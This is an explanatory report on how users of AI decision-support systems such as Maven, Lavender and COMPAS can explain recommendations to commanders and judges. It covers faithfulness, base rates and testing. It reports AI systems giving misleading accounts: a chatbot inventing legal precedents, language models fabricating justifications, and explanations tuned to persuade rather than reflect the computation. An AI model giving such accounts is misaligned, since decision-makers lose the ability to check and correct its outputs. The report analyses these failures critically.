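# Explaining AI Recommendations in Military and Legal Decisions

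## The systems, their users and the people who decide

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers recommendations to a person making a decision. A recommendation is any output that proposes or ranks an action or judgment which that person may accept or reject, such as a vehicle to strike, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or a draft paragraph on what a statute requires. The software does not carry out the decision. Armed forces, courts and law firms all use such systems, and anyone who passes on a recommendation may later have to explain it, that is, say why the system produced that output in that case. The time available for an explanation varies, because the person asking may be a commander who has two minutes or an appeal court that has a year.

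Military and legal settings share two roles, the user and the decision-maker. The user works with the system and passes on its output, and may be an intelligence analyst, a staff officer, a probation officer or a lawyer. The decision-maker has the authority to act and is accountable for the action. Sometimes one person fills both roles, as when a judge uses the system herself to read a risk score.

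*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews what is publicly known about these military tools and sorts them by whether they describe data, predict from it, or prescribe a course of action. The same categories work for court tools, and they help in discussing the three systems used as examples from here on: COMPAS, Lavender and Maven.

### COMPAS and the idea of a score

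COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the oldest and simplest of the three. The American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. Judges in several states later began to see its scores at bail hearings or sentencing. An official fills in a questionnaire of up to 137 items on past arrests, work, schooling, drugs, friends and family, partly from the criminal record and partly by interviewing the defendant. Race is not among the items. The software computes several scores from the answers, including one for the risk of any new offence and one for the risk of a violent offence, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

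The calculation inside the tool is a model, a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output. Northpointe has disclosed the form of its rule for violent offences. The rule takes the defendant's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, record of breaking supervision terms, and education and work history, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. Being older lowers the total. Developers of such tools normally get the weights from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. A statistical procedure adjusts the weights until the rule's outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Northpointe keeps its weights secret, which was at issue in a well-known appeal, *State v. Loomis*.

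People misread the score easily. An 8 means that the defendant falls in the eighth tenth of a comparison group, counting up from the lowest risk, not that the defendant has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. The company's guidance labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The boundaries between these bands are thresholds, values at which people start to treat cases differently. A defendant who scores 7 may differ very little from one who scores 8, but the judge sees the first labelled medium risk and the second high. Whoever sets a threshold also chooses between errors, because lowering the threshold for "high risk" applies that label to more of the people who would reoffend and to more of those who would not.

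### Lavender and the dispute over it

The choice of threshold matters much more when the people who score above it may be killed. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described a system called Lavender, citing several unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Meyer's (2024) summary of the account in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, the army trained a model on photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections to recognise the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives. The training data also included some civil defence workers, which would tend to raise the scores of people whose daily lives and phone use resembled those of rescue workers. The model then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. High scorers became potential targets, as many as 37,000 of them at one point.

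The officers' account of how names were checked is the most relevant to explanation. Nadibaidze and colleagues, citing the same investigation, report that intelligence staff checked a sample of the names by hand for the first two weeks of the war and stopped when the sample was found to be 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held across a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. After that, an officer would spend about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to make sure that the target was male. There was "no requirement to thoroughly check why the machine made those choices", according to a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024).

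The Israeli army rejects nearly all of this. In a June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that no one can be treated as a target solely because he appears in the database. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst has to make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander assesses each strike individually before deciding on it. An earlier statement to the *Guardian*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, denies that the army uses any AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

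Some of this disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The army sets out what its procedures require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did in the opening weeks of a war, and strict procedures can coexist with careless practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts this way, treating Lavender as a repository for looking up persons of interest that staff may in practice have used to validate targets. The accounts still conflict over the score itself, because the army says Lavender describes people and the officers say it makes predictions about them. The public evidence does not settle the matter. The officers are anonymous, Meyer noted that *Fortune* could not verify what they said, and the army has a stake in how its conduct is judged. The figures above, though detailed, are therefore all reported rather than confirmed.

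### The Maven Smart System

Maven's purpose is undisputed because American officials publicize it. Project Maven began in 2017, when intelligence analysts were watching drone video for sixteen hours a day. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon AI chief's testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026) recalls that the first idea was to have computer-vision models, which find objects in images, search the footage and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

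The present Maven system, which Palantir supplies, does much more. It draws on radar, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, troop records and supply data. It puts all of this on one map. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven also recommends actions. Commanders can call up lists of targets by type and have the software rank them by strategic importance, and it will then propose which friendly unit should strike, from what direction and with which munitions.

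Maven does speed up targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, or about 340 a day. In his testimony, Stanley described the time saved as "days into seconds" in one paragraph and "weeks to hours" in another, presumably for different parts of the work. The smaller staff makes it harder to explain a target afterwards, because each of the 20 vouches for far more material than any of the 2,000 did and will usually have read a smaller share of it.

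Use of Maven has grown quickly, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every US combatant command held licences by early 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Since 1 October, the Marine Corps has been opening accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon.

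Recommending and acting are also less separate than the definition of a decision-support system suggests. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions for such software, one of which is automating steps that carry out a decision, such as writing and sending the order to the unit that will fire. A person still decides, but very little then remains to be done before the unit fires.

### Language models in staff work and legal research

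Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training steers the model towards answers that people find useful. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all run on language models.

The Pentagon offers all three to its staff through a portal called GenAI.mil. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited a higher figure from another senior official that same week. A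 weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged in, so one figure was out of date or counted something else. By either count, more than half the workforce has tried the portal.

Much of the work is clerical. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials talking openly about drafting reports to Congress with AI. Stanley told Congress that software agents on the portal (language models set up to carry out a particular task) also give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Language models are used in targeting too. According to Klare, Maven has worked with Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024. Anthropic can no longer supply the US military, and OpenAI and other companies are taking over its role. An investigator who asks next year about a recommendation from last spring may therefore find that the model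 that produced it is no longer available.

Lawyers use the same technology for research and drafting. Legal publishers such as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis sell assistants that search their collections of cases and use a language model to write an answer with citations. Many lawyers ask a general chatbot instead. There is no count of legal users comparable to the Pentagon's, because law firms buy their own software, and states and counties choose their own risk tools.

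Large models are hard to understand even when nothing about them is secret. Older military software often ran on a formula that a person could follow, such as one that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone who had the weights could work out the COMPAS violence score on paper, and a court could in principle order Equivant to hand them over. A large language model has billions of weights, which training adjusted repeatedly to make the model's predictions slightly better. No single weight stands for anything a person would recognise, such as "launcher" or "overruled on appeal", and every output depends on vast numbers of them at once. An engineer can have full access to the weights and still not be able to say why the model cited one case and passed over another, which is why people call such a model a black box. A court order to disclose the weights would not make the model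 understandable.

### From data to reviewer

Suppose a drone films a lorry under some trees. The video reaches Maven along with a week-old satellite picture, a radio intercept and a map layer that a different office maintains. A computer-vision model, trained on images that people had labelled, classifies the lorry as a "missile launcher" with a confidence of 0.87, which is above the threshold, so a yellow box appears. The software ranks the lorry fourth on the day's list and proposes an aircraft and a bomb. A targeting officer, who is the user here, looks at the footage and the intercept and passes the recommendation to the commander, who takes legal advice and approves or refuses the strike. Weeks later an investigator may review all of it, as American investigators did after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

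The question "Why this lorry?" has a different answer at each of these points. The map may be old, the labels in the training data may be poor, somebody may have set the threshold low on a busy day, or the ranking may reflect a priority that the commander dropped last week. Few people in the chain can explain more than their own part of it.

Sentencing follows the same steps more slowly. COMPAS computes a score from the defendant's record and interview answers, a probation officer puts the score into a report, the judge reads the report, and an appeal court may read the judge's reasons.

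| Who asks | In a strike | In a sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker asks the user | The commander asks the targeting officer what the system had to go on | The judge asks the probation officer what lies behind the score |
| The user asks the people behind the system | The officer asks the unit that collected the data, or the contractor's engineers | The officer asks the vendor |
| A reviewer asks the decision-maker and the user | An investigator, or later a court | An appeal court |
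| The person affected asks | Hardly ever beforehand; survivors and families may ask afterwards | The defendant asks through counsel, before sentence |

The two settings differ most in the last row. A defendant can dispute a wrong entry in the questionnaire while it still matters, but the driver of the lorry does not know there is anything to dispute, so only people inside the military can question the recommendation before the strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, says that both the analyst and the commander have to understand how the model arrived at the target and at its stated certainty. In legal research, one person can be both the user and the decision-maker. A lawyer who signs a brief has used the system and decided to file the brief, and the judge will put any questions to her.

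### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. But Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that having a human in the loop does not guarantee careful judgment.

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had made up. His opponents wrote that they could not find the cases, and he could not find them in a legal database either, yet he stood by them until the court pressed him. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Klare uses the term more loosely, for any growing reliance on targeting software. The narrower sense is more useful, because relying on a system that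 happens to be right is not a fault.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or rejecting it more readily than the same advice from a person. A judge might release a defendant with a COMPAS score of 2, read in the newspaper a month later that he has robbed a shop, and stop looking at the scores. Her unaided guesses may be wrong more often than COMPAS is, but she has no count of her own errors to compare with the one she read about.

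## What it means to explain a recommendation

A commander who asks "Why this lorry?" usually wants to know more than why the system picked it, because she has to decide whether to bomb it. An officer could explain to her perfectly how the computer-vision model came to label the lorry a missile launcher, for example by mistaking a shadow for a launch tube, and still leave her no closer to a decision.

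She also needs a justification, the reasons for which she may properly act on the output. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, draws much the same distinction between justification and explanation. A justification shows why a decision is good, but need not describe how anyone reached it.

### Explanation and its neighbours

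Lawyers have some reason to conflate explanation and justification, because a judge is supposed to decide for the reasons she gives. One paragraph of her judgment can therefore both explain the sentence and justify it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as part of a justification. The explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision, and the justification adds why the decision is right and just. This works less well for software, because a factor can raise a risk score without being a reason a court may properly act on.

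Designers met the same problem decades ago with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many early systems explained their decisions simply by putting their rules into words. This proved inadequate, so designers began to add arguments for the decision. Some researchers credited these arguments with making people more willing to adopt the systems. The review also warns that an explanation that relies too much on justification can become persuasion.

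A decision can still need an explanation even when it has a good justification. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) argues, with law and medicine in mind, that if an AI output influenced a decision, the justification may have to include how the system reached that output.

Three other terms describe conditions that make explaining easier. Transparency is how much information people who deal with a system can get about it and its outputs. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. Traceability means that someone can use records to follow an output back to the data, the software version and the people involved. Any of the five can be present without the others.

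| What is present | A case in which the other four are missing |
|---|---|
| Explanation | An engineer is testing a secret black-box model that keeps no logs. She blanks out parts of the lorry's picture one at a time, and the score collapses only when she covers a shadow. She now knows why the model labelled it a launcher, and the answer is no reason to strike. |
| Justification | A patrol watches the crew load a missile. The commander has good reason to strike, but nobody knows why a secret, unlogged black box had already marked the lorry. |
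| Transparency | A company publishes every weight of a large language model. Nobody can make sense of them, and the lawyer who used the model neither saved her question nor checked the answer. |
| Interpretability | A risk tool adds up six numbers, which its developers could do on paper. They keep the formula secret and the court has lost the defendant's questionnaire, so nobody can say why he scored 8 or whether to rely on it. |
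| Traceability | A classified log lists the image, the software version and the officer who approved the strike. The model is a black box, and nobody can work out why it picked the lorry or whether the strike was right. |

Official documents use the terms "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. *AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how the system made a decision, and interpretability to why it made that decision and what the output means to the user.

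A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* departs further from this report's usage. It separates a "rationale", the information on which a decision was based, from a "justification", information that would be enough to choose that decision whether or not the system used it. The draft counts either as an explanation once someone expresses it in a way that people can understand. ISO/IEC published the finished specification that September. A contractor working to the draft's definition could promise an army "explanations" and deliver arguments that the system never used, so a buyer should ask which kind the contractor will provide.

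### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Suppose she reads that a defendant scored high because of his three convictions, when most of the score came from his being 19. She might normally treat youth as a reason for leniency, and she would not know that it had counted against him.

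Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. A developer can train a second model on human-written explanations and use it to write a sentence explaining each of the original model's outputs. The sentences will resemble what a person would write, but nothing in this training makes them reflect the original model's calculation.

A reader cannot tell by reading an explanation carefully whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. They add that better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what mattered, but picks random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the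 answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. A better test is to remove whatever the explanation cites from the input and see whether the output changes.

Complete faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and ask whether that is enough for its use. An officer explaining the lorry's label can leave out a dozen minor influences, but he can't give the launch tube as the reason if the label depended mostly on the shadow.

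Researchers disagree somewhat about whether plausibility is worth pursuing for its own sake. Miller allows that if the aim is to get someone to act well, a less likely explanation that convinces them may sometimes be better. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue. For military strikes and criminal sentences, the warier view seems right. Commanders and judges are there partly to reject recommendations, and they cannot do that properly if somebody has chosen the explanation to win their agreement.

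### Five questions

A user who has to account for a recommendation should be able to answer five questions:

1. What did the system recommend, and over which alternatives?
2. What information did it use, and how old was that information?
3. What in this case moved the output?
4. How often are such outputs wrong in such cases?
5. What did someone check independently, and why is acting warranted?

Only the third question asks for an explanation in the strict sense. The first two establish what there is to explain, the fourth is about reliability, and the fifth asks for a justification.

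The alternatives matter because ranking fourth out of five is different from ranking fourth out of two hundred. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations that keep a human in the loop to consider explaining what the system recommended and how that informed the human decision. The age of the data matters because lorries move and court records change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that sensor placement and enemy deception can also skew military data.

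Error rates need a separate question because they do not explain anything. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise describes a model's uncertainty in a particular case as not really an explanation, but still useful to someone arguing for overturning the decision. A confidence of 0.87 is not an error rate, because the model computes it from the picture, whereas an error rate comes from counting how many of the vehicles it labelled as launchers were something else.

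The count also has to come from similar cases. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, so a good record in the desert is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a forest. Pfaff (2026) argues in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data* that past performance is not enough to justify trusting such systems, and proposes judging whether they fit the environment in which a staff is using them.

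Independent checks can support stronger challenges to an algorithm's decision than explanations can. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the grounds on which a person might contest such a decision. Explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the weaker grounds, such as showing that the system goes wrong somewhere among similar cases. Showing that it went wrong in the case at hand requires other evidence, such as predictive multiplicity, which means that several equally accurate models disagree about the same person.

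*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, suggests designing military systems so that users can check an output against another source of information. That source has to be separate, so if the software has already used a radio intercept to rank the lorry, the officer cannot cite the intercept as confirmation.

The five questions could easily be turned into a form, but people could just as easily fill it in badly. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested an automatic check on the format of decision records. The check accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all blank, and it would also accept a false one. Brandes also read 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny and the setting is different,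 but a targeting file could have the same gap if it recorded a label and an approval without explaining how one led to the other.

### NIST's principles and Miller's contrasts

The best-known official list is shorter and applies to the software. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also published by NIST, hold that an explainable system should meet four principles:

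- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in conditions for which it was designed and when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality on its own, so a false or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. Explanation accuracy is another name for faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy because a system can reach the right answer but give a wrong account of how it did so. Explanation accuracy applies mostly to the answer about what influenced the output. All five answers must be meaningful, and whether they are depends on the listener. Phillips and colleagues accept that a tornado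 warning should be very short, and a commander with two minutes also needs a short explanation.

The knowledge limits principle comes close to addressing the question about errors. In one example, a program that identifies birds should report that it found no bird when given a photograph of an apple, and that the picture is too poor when given a blurred photograph of a bird. But a program could flag every blurred picture even if nobody had counted its mistakes on the clear ones. None of the four principles requires an independent check or a reason to act. This omission is understandable in a list about software, because a system cannot independently check itself.

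Miller's main finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected. Miller calls this expected alternative the foil, and people often leave it unsaid. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened a door and is told that she was hot. That answers his question if he had expected her to leave the door shut, but not if he wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would be an equally good reason to turn it on. Similarly, "It's a long vehicle with a heavy load" does not help a commander who suspects that the lorry carries pipes.

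The foil can also be a different object or a different time. The commander may be asking why the software marked this lorry and not the one parked beside it, or why it marked the lorry today but not yesterday. These questions have different answers, so the officer should ask which one she means. Asking may save him work, because he then has to explain only the difference between the two cases.

Miller also reports that people find probabilities unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with a cause. An answer such as "87 per cent" is therefore a poor explanation of why a system made a recommendation, although it can still help the user decide how far to rely on the output.

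The five questions draw on Miller, since the alternatives named in the first answer are likely foils for the third. They also guard against relying on contrasts alone. A commander worried about pipes will not think to ask how old the satellite picture is, but the officer should tell her anyway.

### A target nomination

The lorry under the trees can serve as a worked example, with invented details. An officer who says "The system gave it 87 per cent" has explained the recommendation poorly. That is only part of an answer to the first question, since it leaves out even what else the vehicle might be. Real software may not offer much more. The ICRC's example of a typical output is a prediction, with 85 per cent confidence, that a vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and advice to hit it with long-range artillery.

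In the good explanation, the number after each sentence shows which question it answers.

> The system labelled this lorry a missile launcher, and its next guess, at 8 per cent, was a pipe carrier. (1) It ranked the lorry fourth of the twelve vehicles on today's list. (1) The label comes from drone video shot at 06:10, forty minutes ago. (2) The ranking also used a radio intercept from last night and a satellite picture that is a week old. (2) What made the difference was the lifting arm under the tube: when I mask the arm, the launcher score drops from 87 per cent to 31 and "pipe carrier" comes out first. (3) Last month we checked 40 vehicles under trees that it had labelled as launchers, and 11 were something else. (4) An analyst who hadn't seen the label watched film from a second drone and saw the crew raise the tube at 06:35, which you wouldn't do with a load of pipes. (5) She saw nobody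 nearby except the crew. (5) I think it's a launcher getting ready to fire, and I recommend the strike if the legal adviser agrees. (5)

This explanation takes a little over a minute to give. The unit's own count, 29 right out of 40, is about 73 per cent, well below the 87 per cent shown on the screen, and forty vehicles is a small sample. The case therefore depends mostly on the analyst's observation. Without it, the explanation should have ended with a request for more time over the target.

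The legal adviser comes in at the end because the software's label does not determine whether the lorry is a lawful target. The ICRC insists that people must make that judgment.

### A pretrial risk score

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release a man called Hall until his trial for theft. The county uses a tool, invented for this example, that adds up points and sorts defendants into three risk bands: low, medium (4 to 6 points) and high (7 or more). A poor explanation from a pretrial services officer would be "He scored 8, which is high risk." This gives the judge the score and its label, but not what the label leads to or what it is based on. A good explanation follows.

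> The tool put Mr Hall in the high band, for which the county's chart recommends a detention hearing; for the medium band it recommends release with supervision. (1) It used his age, his court record as of yesterday and his answers in an interview on Monday. (2) He got two points for being under 25, two for another open case and four for two missed court dates. (3) With one missed date fewer he would have had 6 points and been in the medium band. (3) Of the defendants with 8 points whom the county released in the past three years, 34 in 100 missed a hearing or had a new arrest. (4) We can't know what the ones we kept in jail would have done. (4) His lawyer told me that Mr Hall was in jail on one of the dates he supposedly missed, and the jail's log, which the tool doesn't use, confirms it. (5) That leaves him with 6 points, and I recommend release with supervision. (5)

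The officer's recommendation here differs from the tool's. An explanation is supposed to help the judge decide, and sometimes it will show that the output was wrong. This explanation was also much easier to make faithful than the officer's account of the lorry, because the tool just adds up points.

"Wrong" means different things in the two examples. The label is wrong if the lorry is not a launcher, but a score of 8 describes a group, so a single defendant who turns up for his hearing does not refute it. The county can at least count missed hearings among the people it released. An army may find it harder to count its errors, because a strike can destroy the evidence that the label was mistaken.

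### Hard cases

Suppose the software had also generated a paragraph about the lifting arm, and the officer read it aloud to the commander without understanding it. The paragraph could explain the label to her even though it explained nothing to him. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* holds that whether a text explains anything depends partly on the recipient's knowledge, goals and situation. But the officer has only passed the paragraph on. He cannot tell her whether the model would still pick "launcher" without the arm, and he does not know whether the paragraph accurately describes how the model chose the label. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications. He would do better to tell her that the software wrote the paragraph and that he hasn't checked it, so that she knows it still needs checking.

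Someone may instead understand the model but not the case at hand. A contractor's engineer may know how the network was trained and how often it failed in tests but not have watched this morning's video. Similarly, a statistician may testify about a risk tool's weights without having seen Hall's record. ISO/IEC would call what they offer a global explanation, which describes how a model generally arrives at its predictions, rather than a local explanation of a single prediction. They can help with error rates, but they have not explained the recommendation because they cannot say what influenced this output or whether anyone checked it.

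The hardest case is a user who gives good reasons that the system never used. Suppose the model reacted to a shadow, but the officer tells an investigator that it flagged the lorry because the crew was raising the tube. The raised tube may fully justify the strike, but the officer's explanation of the recommendation is false. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that rules it out by distinguishing faithfulness to a model from correct arguments for the task. The mistake matters even if the strike was right, because nobody will fix the model and it may flag another lorry because of a similar shadow.

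An officer can give a false explanation without lying. Phillips and colleagues review experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made, without noticing the mismatch. An officer who accepted a label at 06:50 and explains himself in October may sincerely remember checks that came later or never happened. Brandes makes the related point that a record written after the event may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. The officer's best protection is a note written before the strike that records the basis for the model's output and his own reasons in separate entries.

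## Whether tested accuracy can replace an explanation

Explaining a recommendation faithfully takes work, and there is a serious argument that the work is often unnecessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and patients did well to take it because it worked. Perhaps a commander or a judge can treat a system with a good enough record in the same way. The argument has three premises:

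1. The purpose of explaining a recommendation is to show the decision-maker when to rely on the system.
2. Testing shows this better than explanations do.
3. People cannot accurately report their own reasoning either, yet commanders and judges act on their advice.

The conclusion depends on the first two premises. The premise about people answers the objection that it would be reckless to take advice from a system that cannot explain it. Medicine has had the same debate. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

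### What explanations are for

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that soldiers need to predict how a weapon will behave but seldom need to explain it. Anti-radiation missiles, for instance, home in on radar signals. A soldier who knows when such a missile works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without an engineer's understanding of why. Wood accepts that explanations help engineers design an opaque AI system or trace a fault in it, but he thinks they help the people who use it in combat much less. If a weapon acts without human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation. If somebody can intervene, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long to read.

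Explanations can also mislead. In an example Wood borrows from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a program classifies a picture of a dog and highlights the parts that count as evidence for each possible label. The highlighting for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the highlighting for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the husky version would probably find it reassuring.

But explanations do more than show when to rely on a system. A defendant wants to know what he can dispute, and the law often requires reasons for the decision in his own case. Defenders of testing can reasonably reply that the law requires the judge's reasons, not an account of how the software works. A judge can rely on a blood test without knowing the chemistry, they argue, so she could also cite a well-tested risk score as one fact among several.

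The case of Mr Hall shows the limit of this reply. A lawyer who knows that missed court dates raised the score can dispute one of them, as Hall's lawyer did. Nobody would have learned from the tool's error rate, however low, that the jail's log was worth checking. Wood's exception for tracing faults is also broader than it first seems, because an investigator who asks why a strike went wrong is tracing a fault.

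### How far test results carry

A good test record can quickly lose its value when conditions change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Air Force Times dates to 2021. The program did well with a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When a different sensor looked almost straight down for several missiles, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

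The obvious remedy is more testing, from above, in snow and with decoys. An explanation could not have replaced those tests, because an officer could have known exactly how the program recognised a missile from the side and still had no idea of its error rate from overhead. Explanations can, however, help testers decide which conditions to test. If engineers find that a model labels lorries by their shadows, they can expect errors on a cloudy day before the model has made any.

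More testing also requires more staff, but the office that oversees the testing of American weapons has shrunk. The defence secretary cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). Congress's audit office, the GAO, later found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). Meanwhile, in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of release. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that such models do too many tasks and change too often to be tested once and then fielded indefinitely. Even if the argument for relying on tests is sound in principle, it may not apply to a model that nobody has had time to test properly.

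### What "90 per cent accurate" leaves out

Even a sound test misleads a user who doesn't know what it measured. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for membership of an armed group, and 200 of them (2 per cent) are members. The system flags 90 per cent of the members and 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Non-members | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
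| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged people are members, which is about 27 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer without the table:

P(member, if flagged) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

The share is so low because non-members outnumber members by 49 to 1, so 5 per cent of non-members is more people than 90 per cent of members. The 2 per cent is the base rate, meaning how common membership is among the people screened, and people who hear an accuracy figure tend to forget the base rate.

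Now suppose an officer tells his commander that the system is "90 per cent accurate". He means that it catches 90 per cent of members. She may well take him to mean that a flagged man is 90 per cent likely to be one, when in fact the man is probably not a member at all. The officer could just as honestly have said "95 per cent", since the system classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 people correctly. By that measure a system that never flagged anybody would do better still, at 98 per cent. (The 90 per cent in the officers' account of Lavender seems to have been a different quantity again, the share of checked names that were right.)

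The result also depends on the proportion of members in the test sample. A vendor who tests the same system on a sample in which half the people are members will find that about 95 per cent of those it flags are members. He can report that figure truthfully, but it will be far too high for a city in which members are rare.

So the officer has left out the base rate, the false alarm rate and the kind of people the system was tested on. He has also told her nothing about the man in front of them. A user should be able to answer five questions, and "90 per cent accurate" only partly answers the fourth, which is how often such outputs are wrong.

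Suppose he gives a better answer, "27 per cent". That figure still describes a group of 670 people. If the system flagged this man because he phoned three members last week, and an analyst finds that he repairs phones for half the neighbourhood, the commander should put the man's chances of being a member well below 27 per cent. Defenders of testing can reply that every judgment about an individual rests on generalisations, including the analyst's belief that a phone repairer has innocent reasons to call people. The commander would then just need a narrower average, such as how often the system is right about repairers. This reply is partly right, but nobody can choose the right narrower group without knowing which facts affected the output. The groups also soon become too small to give a reliable average. For example, the unit that checked its labels on vehicles under trees had only 40 cases.

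### Knowing a system as a handler knows a dog

Wood wants familiarity in place of an explanation, not just an accuracy figure. His model is the combat assault dog, whose handler has no access to its reasons but knows when it will behave and, just as usefully, when it will misbehave. An animal psychologist might be better than the handler at explaining dogs but worse at predicting this one. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has six ways of sniffing, and Wood can tell the sniff that means there might be food from the one that means there is. He doubts that a description would help a stranger, who could be told that one sniff is faster but wouldn't know what it was faster than.

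Wood would therefore give AI combat systems dedicated handlers who train alongside them. He worries that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and hand systems to poorly trained people because the software comes with explanations. He cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He thinks a more explainable combat system would not have helped, because the failures were in how the crew worked with the system and with other units.

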